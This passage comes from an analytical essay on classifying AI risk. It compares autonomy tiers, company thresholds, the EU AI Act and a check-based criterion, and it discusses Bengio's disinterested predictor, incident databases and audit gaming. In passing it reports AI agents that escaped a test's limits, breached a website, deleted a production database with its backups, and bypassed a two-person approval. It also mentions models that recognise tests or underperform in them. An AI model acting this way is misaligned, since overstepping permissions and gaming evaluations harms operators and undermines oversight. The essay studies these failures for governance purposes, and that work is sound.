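This reply looks stronger in hindsight than it is. Before July, AISI had tested earlier models with open internet access and judged the risk acceptable. An assessor who relied on that experience might well have agreed. An assessor using the functional criterion would have flagged the test in time only by asking what Mythos 5 could do with the connection.

For a capable agent, the planted errors have to come from an adversary of similar ability. Testers could remove the model's filters and instruct it to attack a copy of the barrier in a sealed environment, then repeat the test whenever the model or its tools change. They would also need many attempts, because a barrier that survives 25 independent attacks could still have a failure rate as high as 11%, at 95% confidence.

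Ordering the attack also lets testers measure the barrier rather than the model's inclinations, though a model could still hold back its full ability. Testers who instead wait to see whether a model misbehaves learn little if it recognises the test and behaves well. Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of such a test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, but newer Anthropic models did so far more often.

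In October, AISI (2026) adopted much the same principle for its own work, writing that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. Makers of medical software similarly classify a program on the assumption that it will fail.

The defenders of capability tiers are still right about the many cases where nobody can build a realistic copy of the barrier to test the model against, or nobody trusts the model to try its hardest in the test. In those cases, a high capability rating is a good reason to assume the barrier will fail. Company thresholds that trigger new safeguards can help identify when to make that assumption, even if they rank actual harm poorly.

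### A strong predictor with no goals

An AI that is superb at answering questions but never acts would rank at the bottom of a scale based on autonomy. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, hopes to build such a system and has thought hard about how it could still be dangerous. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers can train a system to predict agents and the consequences of actions without making it an agent. "Disinterested" means that training gives the system no stake in what happens after it answers.

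In this design, if a web page contains the claim that a drug is safe, the training data record only that the claim appears there. The predictor still has to estimate whether the drug is safe. The aim is to have the predictor treat the goals that people express in their writing as evidence to explain, rather than adopt them.

Training then pushes the predictor towards a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that a perfectly consistent reasoner would reach by updating a prior on the data. For a question *y* in context *x*, the predictor's answer *Q*(*y* | *x*) should approximate the posterior probability *P*ₙ(*y* | *x*), where *n* is the number of examples in the data. This training never rewards an answer for its effects, whereas developers often train chatbots on human ratings, which reward answers that people like.

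Before the system releases a prediction, a guardrail estimates how much releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm compared with withholding it. If the increase exceeds a threshold, the system withholds the prediction. Suppose the chance of harm is 0.1% if the system withholds the prediction and 1% if it releases it. The odds rise about tenfold, so the natural log-odds rise by about 2.3. With a threshold of 1, the system would withhold the prediction.

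Bengio and colleagues count releasing an answer as an action with consequences. They define a predictor as dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would make the harm too likely, whether or not it has anything like a goal. This is very close to the functional criterion, even though these researchers consider hidden agency the root of the problem.

The case for safety rests partly on how few of the possible predictors could cause a disaster despite the guardrail. They would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and training contains no signal that would favour them. Suppose a disaster requires 20 particular wrong answers, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of arising by accident. The chance of all 20 occurring together would be one in 10²⁰.

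If the argument works, a more capable system would be a better check on itself, whereas greater capability usually weakens checks. More computing power would bring the predictor closer to the honest posterior, which should improve both its answers and the guardrail's forecasts of harm.

However, the proof assumes that dangerous predictors are rare and that training does not happen to concentrate on them. Bengio and colleagues specify what the data preparation must achieve but do not provide a finished method for it. My invented example also assumes that errors are independent, but a single misconception could produce many related errors.

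A more practical weakness is that the guardrail relies on the predictor whose answers it checks. Suppose the data contain nothing about a hazard in a new industrial process. The predictor may recommend the process as efficient, and the guardrail, relying on the same data, may forecast no harm. In Ghanem's terms, the maker and the checker would fail on the same case. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is relative to what the data support, and they exclude harm from honest mistakes due to a lack of data or computing power. An outside check, such as a trial run of the process, would therefore still be needed.

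### When people supply the planning

Bengio and colleagues also exclude cases where people deliberately use an honest predictor to do harm. Such misuse could cause a catastrophe even if the machine has no agency. People already plan and seek power, so a very capable system might need to contribute only the ability. Many accounts of AI catastrophe instead require the system itself to combine that ability with planning and an understanding of how to gain power.

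Someone with an accurate predictor could list 1,000 plans, ask how likely each is to succeed and carry out the one rated most likely. If only one plan would work, a random choice would succeed 0.1% of the time, while a near-perfect predictor would almost always identify the right one. A short program could do the same without the person, which would make the predictor part of an agent. Bengio and colleagues accept that their guarantees do not rule this out, but they want any such program to be open to audit and subject to the guardrail.

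Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, is a partial precedent. It had no goals of its own, and people spent years planning the operation. It was also a narrow weapon that came nowhere near causing a global catastrophe, so it is much stronger evidence that people and software can divide the work this way than that the result could be as large as feared.

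The person and the machine together do have agency, as a critic might object, but a risk tier applies to the machine, so scoring the machine's autonomy would leave out the person's plans. A better objection is that the need for human direction limits misuse. One person can supervise only so many systems, and a group leaves messages, payments and purchases for investigators to find. Human-directed misuse may therefore be easier to interrupt than an agent that works alone at machine speed.

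Some people who make this argument also expect strong predictors to become dangerous before capable agents do, because AI might become highly capable well before it can plan reliably. The incidents of 2026 are evidence against that order, since the most capable models already carry out long tasks as agents. Strong predictors could still become dangerous, but they no longer look like the earlier threat.

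Having a human in the loop also offers no protection here. The system would score lower for autonomy because a person reads the predictor's answers and decides what to do, but that person, like a landlord approving a high rent, wants the outcome that harms others. An effective check has to be outside the user's control, such as a restriction on who can ask questions or a guardrail that the user cannot remove. A developer that publishes the model's weights can no longer enforce either.

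## The cases classified under both approaches

A fair comparison can use only what people knew, or could easily have found out, when each system went into use. For example, an assessor in 2013 could have learned that Dutch officials would not know why the risk model had selected a file, but not that the cabinet would later resign. The table below assumes that the current EU AI Act applied to every system, although most of the cases come from outside the EU and several are older than the Act.

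The table uses the three-point autonomy scale from the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*. Autonomy is low if a person must approve every action, medium if the system acts but a person can intervene, and high if it runs with no real-time oversight. The next column shows only whether an AI company's framework for frontier models covers the system. Under the functional criterion, a system rates high if its wrong outputs could do serious harm and nobody has shown that a check would stop most of them.

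| Case | Autonomy | Company thresholds | AI Act | Functional criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch benefit model | Low | Not covered | High-risk | High |
| Robodebt | High (disputed) | Not covered | Possibly outside the Act | High |
| Social media feeds | High (disputed) | Not covered | Not high-risk | Unclear at launch |
| RealPage | Low or medium | Not covered | Not high-risk | High if tenants' losses count |
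| Epic's sepsis alarm | Low | Not covered | Probably high-risk | High for missed cases, low for false alarms |
| Face recognition in Detroit | Low | Not covered | High-risk | High |
| Agents in the UK test | High | Covered | Use not listed | High (disputed) |
| Agent in the Medicare breach | High | Covered | Use not listed | High (disputed) |
| Reviewed coding agent | Medium | Depends on the model | Use not listed | High until tested, then usually low |

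### The disputed ratings

Robodebt and the feeds rate high for autonomy because nobody approved each debt or ranking. But a scale that measures planning and tool use would put both at the bottom, since neither system planned anything. Both meanings of autonomy are in use. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) puts software that approves or declines card payments within milliseconds in its highest autonomy tier, although the software is an ordinary classifier. Robodebt would have been included in a tier for systems that act without approval, but not in a tier for "agentic AI".

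The autonomy of RealPage's software was low where a manager approved each rent and medium where the landlord used automatic acceptance, so the company could not have given the software a single autonomy rating before selling it.

In the AI Act column, Robodebt may fall outside the Act because it applied fixed arithmetic and inferred nothing. The Dutch model learned its weights from examples, so the Act's definition of AI probably covers it, and its profiling of people rules out an exemption. The sepsis alarm is probably high-risk because EU law generally treats software that helps clinicians diagnose patients as a medical device and usually requires an outside assessment. Police searches of stored photos fall under biometrics. RealPage is not included because the "essential services" on the Act's list include credit scoring and some insurance pricing but not rents.

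Neither a hacking exercise nor research into medical spending is on the list of high-risk uses. The models behind both agents would probably be in the Act's tier for systemic risk because of the computing power used to train them, but that tier's duties fall on the developer, so they would not have required the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) to monitor its test. The companies' own thresholds have a similar gap. They require safeguards for dangerous models, but AISI had deliberately turned off the developers' filters, and OpenAI's internal agent lacked the usual ones.

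The feeds are the hardest case for the functional criterion. When a ranked feed launched, an assessor would have known that it reached millions of people and that nobody checked the sequence of posts, but would have had little evidence of how severe the harm could be. In Myanmar, the potential severity was clearer by early 2015, when deadly violence had already broken out and Facebook had two reviewers who could read Burmese. Those facts would have justified a high rating there more than two years before the massacres.

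RealPage's rating depends on whether an unfairly high rent counts as an error. An assessor who asked only landlords would have concluded that the system was well reviewed. The sepsis alarm gets two ratings because clinicians can check the alerts it raises but have nothing to check when it misses a case. If it must have a single rating, that rating should be based on the missed cases. Detroit's face recognition system gets a high risk rating because the department assumed detectives would investigate each match and had not tested whether they did.

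The agents' high ratings depend on the rule that an untested barrier does not count. An assessor who relied on AISI's experience with earlier models would have rated the July test low. A high rating before the event is even harder to defend for OpenAI's agent, because it had an ordinary research task. To justify that rating, an assessor would have needed to know that the agent could break into a website, which is a question about capability.

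The coding agent's rating depends on when its work is reviewed and what permissions it has. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of the rental software company PocketOS and all the backups in nine seconds (OECD, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, 2026). The outage lasted 30 hours. A review the next morning could not have prevented this. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a required two-person approval and took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. A low rating is reasonable only if the agent cannot act before the review, testers have measured how often reviewers catch errors, and a missed error would not be catastrophic.

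### Harmful systems rated low and harmless ones rated high

The autonomy scale gives its lowest rating to the Dutch model, the sepsis alarm and Detroit's face recognition, and to RealPage's software where managers approved the rents. In each case a person had to act on the output before it had consequences, but did not stop most of the harmful outputs. The scale does better with Robodebt and the feeds, if autonomy means acting without approval. Company thresholds leave out all six of the systems that are not frontier models. The AI Act's high-risk tier certainly includes two of those six and probably includes the sepsis alarm.

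Each approach also rates some harmless systems high. The autonomy scale gives a high rating to a program that feeds random inputs to other software in an isolated test environment. A capability threshold could do the same for a powerful model that answers trivia questions on a sealed computer. The AI Act puts a benefits office's AI system in the high-risk tier even if staff catch nearly every error.

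The functional criterion would at first have given a high risk rating to the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, though its staff turned out to resist many of the wrong scores. Treating every untested check as absent will therefore burden some organisations that have good checks. It will also overrate the risk of a system that has no check but is almost never wrong, such as a program that adds up pension contributions, unless the assessor takes the error rate into account.

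### Unchecked outputs that hardly matter

A rule based only on whether anyone checks the outputs would put music recommendations in the top tier. Suppose a music service recommends 100 million songs a day with no one reviewing them, and listeners dislike 30 million and skip each of those after ten seconds. Together, listeners lose about nine and a half years of time each day, but someone who skips five songs a day loses about five hours a year and can turn the recommendations off.

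The harm formula therefore needs a minimum severity below which errors don't count towards a tier, however many there are. The minimum should apply to the total harm one person suffers over months, not to each output. Otherwise it would exclude a feed that shows a depressed teenager thousands of individually mild posts. Robodebt's average debt of about $4,000 is far above any sensible minimum.

A spam filter can do more damage than a music service, since it may hide a job offer. It still belongs in the low tier because the message usually stays in a junk folder for some weeks, where the recipient can look for it, and the sender can telephone. The same filter would need a higher tier if a hospital used it to delete referral letters without telling anyone.

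Automated moderation falls in between. In July 2026, Discord's system reportedly wrongly banned more than 8,000 users over harmless images (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). Losing an account can cut someone off from friends or customers, but the company can restore it, so a quick appeal would be a reasonable check even though it comes after the error.

### Why the table can't settle the matter

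Eight of the nine systems are in the table because something went wrong, and the ninth is invented. A sample like this can't show how often either approach is right. Suppose ten of 1,000 systems do serious harm. A rule that rated all 1,000 as high-risk would be right about all ten, but it wouldn't help anyone decide where to spend money.

Hindsight also helps the functional criterion. Many assessors in 2013 would have called the Dutch officials' manual review effective oversight. People who know the outcome immediately notice that nobody told the reviewers why a family was on their list. The criterion also draws on guidance that regulators wrote after similar failures, so its fit with them is to be expected.

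The right tier would not necessarily have prevented the harm either. Officials chose the Dutch all-or-nothing policy, and detectives chose how to run the Detroit line-up. A high tier could have led to better checks on the software, but ministers and managers could have kept the same policies.

In a better test, independent raters would classify a random sample of systems before anyone knew the outcome, and researchers would count the harm some years later. The raters would often disagree. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research assigned AI Act risk levels to ten incidents. Their agreement was 0.56, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Four of the eight language models tested did worse than chance against the reviewers' agreed answers until the project improved the instructions. Ten incidents are too few for a firm conclusion, but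 raters might well agree less on the functional criterion, because it requires more knowledge of a workplace than a list of uses does.

### What incident databases can and can't add

Public databases contain thousands of cases, but the share that involves agents depends heavily on the definition. Wang and colleagues searched 3,754 records in two databases and found 695 incidents involving agents. They also checked 280 of the records their search had not picked out and found 23 more. At that rate the search missed about 230, so agents would be involved in roughly a quarter of all records. But their definition is broad enough to include chatbots and voice assistants. Atherton, who edits reports for the AI Incident Database, put only 11 of the 148 incidents added from May to July 2026 in a group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. For the previous three months, Atherton counted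 seven agentic or operational failures among 109 incidents. Together, these make up about 7% of the incidents for the six months.

Of Wang and colleagues' 695 incidents, 65% occurred at low autonomy, where the user took part in each step, and 35% at high autonomy. All 12 kinds of failure they identified appeared at both levels, but autonomy affected the form a failure took. The high-autonomy cases included irreversible actions and harm to people who had never used the agent. These are good reasons to consider autonomy when estimating severity, even if it is a poor basis for setting the whole tier.

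MIT reports that generators of video, voices and images, including deepfake tools, now account for around half of all incidents in the AI Incident Database. People often use these tools to deceive others, so the figure is little help in classifying a benefits model. MIT also used a language model to sort the incidents by AI Act level. It placed 5% in the banned tier and 26% in the high-risk tier, leaving about two thirds in neither. MIT calls these results indicative.

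The strongest apparent evidence for autonomy tiers comes from Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*. They examined 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, and found real harm in 8% of the cases with the least autonomy and 54% of those with the most. Separating the records by how they became public changes the picture:

| Records | Assistant | Approval needed | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
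|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7 of 83 (8%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 40 of 169 (24%) | 32 of 59 (54%) |
| Attacks and accidents in real use | 6 of 7 | 2 of 2 | 40 of 52 | 30 of 33 |
| Flaws that researchers found | 1 of 76 | 0 of 23 | 0 of 117 | 2 of 26 |

At every level of autonomy, most records of attacks and accidents in real use involve harm, while almost no records of flaws found by researchers do. The share of records involving harm rises with autonomy overall, largely because of the mix of these two kinds of record. Most records about assistants describe a flaw reported before it hurt anyone. Kumar and colleagues therefore reject the idea that their figures show an effect of autonomy.

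The registry can't support the functional criterion either. It leaves out classifiers that decide eligibility or rank people, which excludes systems like the Dutch model. In 390 of its 487 records, the sources do not show how any safeguard performed. Kumar and colleagues note that "controls that hold are seldom reported". Atherton's earlier roundup includes a rare exception, in which a clinician stepped in after a sepsis alert prompted a possibly unsuitable infusion for a dialysis patient.

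Counts of incidents also ignore their size. A scheme that wrongly bills hundreds of thousands of people can be a single record. So can a case in Wang and colleagues' collection, in which a German man's Alexa played loud music at 2 am until the police unplugged it. Editors' choices also affect the totals. Atherton added a large group of incidents from Kosovo after deciding to search the local press there. In mid-November 2026, the AI Incident Database had reached incident number 1828, while the OECD's monitor, which also includes hazards that could plausibly lead to harm, listed about 19,000 entries. Because people underreport harm from AI, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) treats even a database that counts some events twice as a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. But a lower bound on the total doesn't show which kinds of system do the most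 harm.

### Schemes that combine both approaches

Several recent schemes consider autonomy alongside consequences and controls. In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) define risk as the likelihood and severity of a harm given its context and controls. They argue that safety depends on how models, tools and data interact, not on the model alone.

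The TrustX framework, ARC, applies a similar idea by rating an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, reversibility and "blast radius", meaning how widely a failure could spread. A 3 on any dimension puts the agent in the high tier, even if it scores low on the other eleven. An agent at the highest of Feng, McDonald and Zhang's five autonomy levels also goes in the high tier.

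ARC would probably have rated the Dutch model high. The framework includes decision support systems among its seven types of agent and gives any public-facing system the maximum score for blast radius. But a music service would get the same score, since it also faces the public. A 3 on any of the twelve dimensions is enough for the high tier, so many systems will reach it. If each dimension had an independent 10% chance of a 3, about 72% of systems would rate high. ARC also calculates an average, but under the published rules the tier depends only on the highest score. The average never changes the tier because an agent that averages more than 1 already has a score of at least 2 on some dimension.

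ARC sets the tier first and then selects controls to match, so proof that a check works can't lower the tier. Hsu and colleagues give such proof a much larger role. Their draft, whose first author is a former acting head of the main US regulator of national banks, proposes an "Agent Reliability Profile" for each agent a financial firm uses. The profile records the agent's autonomy tier, the setting it may work in, the actions it may and may not take, and the controls around it. The firm then claims that the agent works reliably within those limits, and testers try to disprove this.

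There are five autonomy tiers. At T0, the system only reads or suggests. At T1, a person starts each action, and at T2, a person approves every important step of a longer task. A T3 agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is unsure. A T4 agent works without approval, but software blocks any action outside the agent's limits and brings the agent to a tested safe state if something fails.

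The choice between T2 and T3 depends on evidence of how people review the agent's work. If the approval records show that reviewers accept everything by reflex, the agent is at T3, no matter what the firm's policy requires. For example, RealPage's system would be reclassified as T3 if a manager approved its long list of rents every morning without reading them. Using this evidence fixes the main weakness of scales that record only whether a person is present.

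Hsu and colleagues also argue that a well-built T4 system with a tested safe state may be safer than a T3 system whose human fallback is unreliable. If each system makes 1,000 errors, a person at T3 who catches 30% of them lets 700 through, while T4 software that blocks 95% lets 50 through. The argument is sound where a safe state exists, as it does for a trading program that can stop trading. It's harder to apply to a benefits office, where stopping a payment may leave a family without rent money and continuing it may create a debt, or to a sepsis alarm, where doing nothing is the dangerous failure.

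The draft grades actions mainly by how hard they are to reverse, from reading a file to moving money or creating further agents. On that measure alone, a fully autonomous agent that only reads is less risky than an assistant that drafts a bank transfer for one-click approval. But the profiles don't cover fairness, which is left to other frameworks, so a reliable profile would not have shown whom the Dutch model tended to select. Hsu and colleagues say the next step is to compile profiles for real deployments, so nobody yet knows whether the profiles predict incidents.

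### Gaming, decay and the cost of testing

Companies will add reviewers in name only if that puts a system in a lower tier. The remedy is to give credit only for errors that reviewers are shown to catch, but a company can game that measurement too, perhaps by planting easy errors or warning its staff that a test is coming. This would be harder if an outside assessor chose the errors and the date. Hsu and colleagues reserve their highest level of assurance for independent tests, but they admit that firms have an incentive to seek favourable ratings and that only trials can show whether the countermeasures are enough. A regulator could also cap the credit for human review, as the Air Force's test centre does. Tiers based on purpose or capability can also be gamed, since a provider can describe a system's purpose vaguely and a model may underperform in a capability test.

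Checks also become less reliable over time. Hsu and colleagues report that the payments company Stripe merges more than 1,300 agent-written code changes a week after human review. At ten minutes each, that would be about 217 hours of reading a week, and few people stay alert while reviewing work that is nearly always correct. A tier that depends on a check must therefore expire. In the draft's example of a reviewed coding agent, the profile lasts one month, or until the model, its tools or its controls change materially.

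The longer the interval between tests, the more harm a failed check can do. If the careful benefits office's catch rate drops from 90% to 30%, an extra 2,400 errors get through each year. If the drop is equally likely at any time, it goes unnoticed for half the interval on average. Yearly tests would therefore allow about 1,200 extra errors before anyone found out, and monthly tests about 100.

Monthly testing is practical for an office of that size. If reviewers spend 20 minutes on a file, 100 planted errors a month take 400 hours a year, compared with more than 33,000 hours for the office's 100,000 real claims. An employer with 200 applicants a year could not do the same, because a single test of that size would increase its yearly workload by half. Small users could pool their results if they work in similar ways, or accept the higher tier. Testing automated barriers is easier to scale.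 Ghosh and colleagues ran security attacks on a research assistant about 2,600 times with its defences and about 2,600 times without them, so the risk before and after safeguards can be compared directly.

Employers can also use planted errors to discipline staff. Hsu and colleagues call for labour protections and safeguards against punitive use. These measures are fair to reviewers and protect the measurement, because reviewers who fear punishment may reject correct outputs to be safe.

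Dividing the duties between developer and customer is harder, because the developer can't see the customer's checks and the customer usually can't examine the model. In a workable division, the developer would test capabilities, disclose the errors it has found and supply realistic wrong outputs. The customer would plant these outputs and measure how many its staff catch. A customer that refused to do this would stay in the tier for systems with no check.

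Many firms now fall between the two roles because their staff build agents on a shared internal platform. Hsu and colleagues report that 20,000 employees do this at the bank BNY. They propose testing the platform's limits once and letting every agent on it rely on the result. This saves a lot of money, but if one agent gets past the platform's limits, every profile that relies on them becomes invalid at once.
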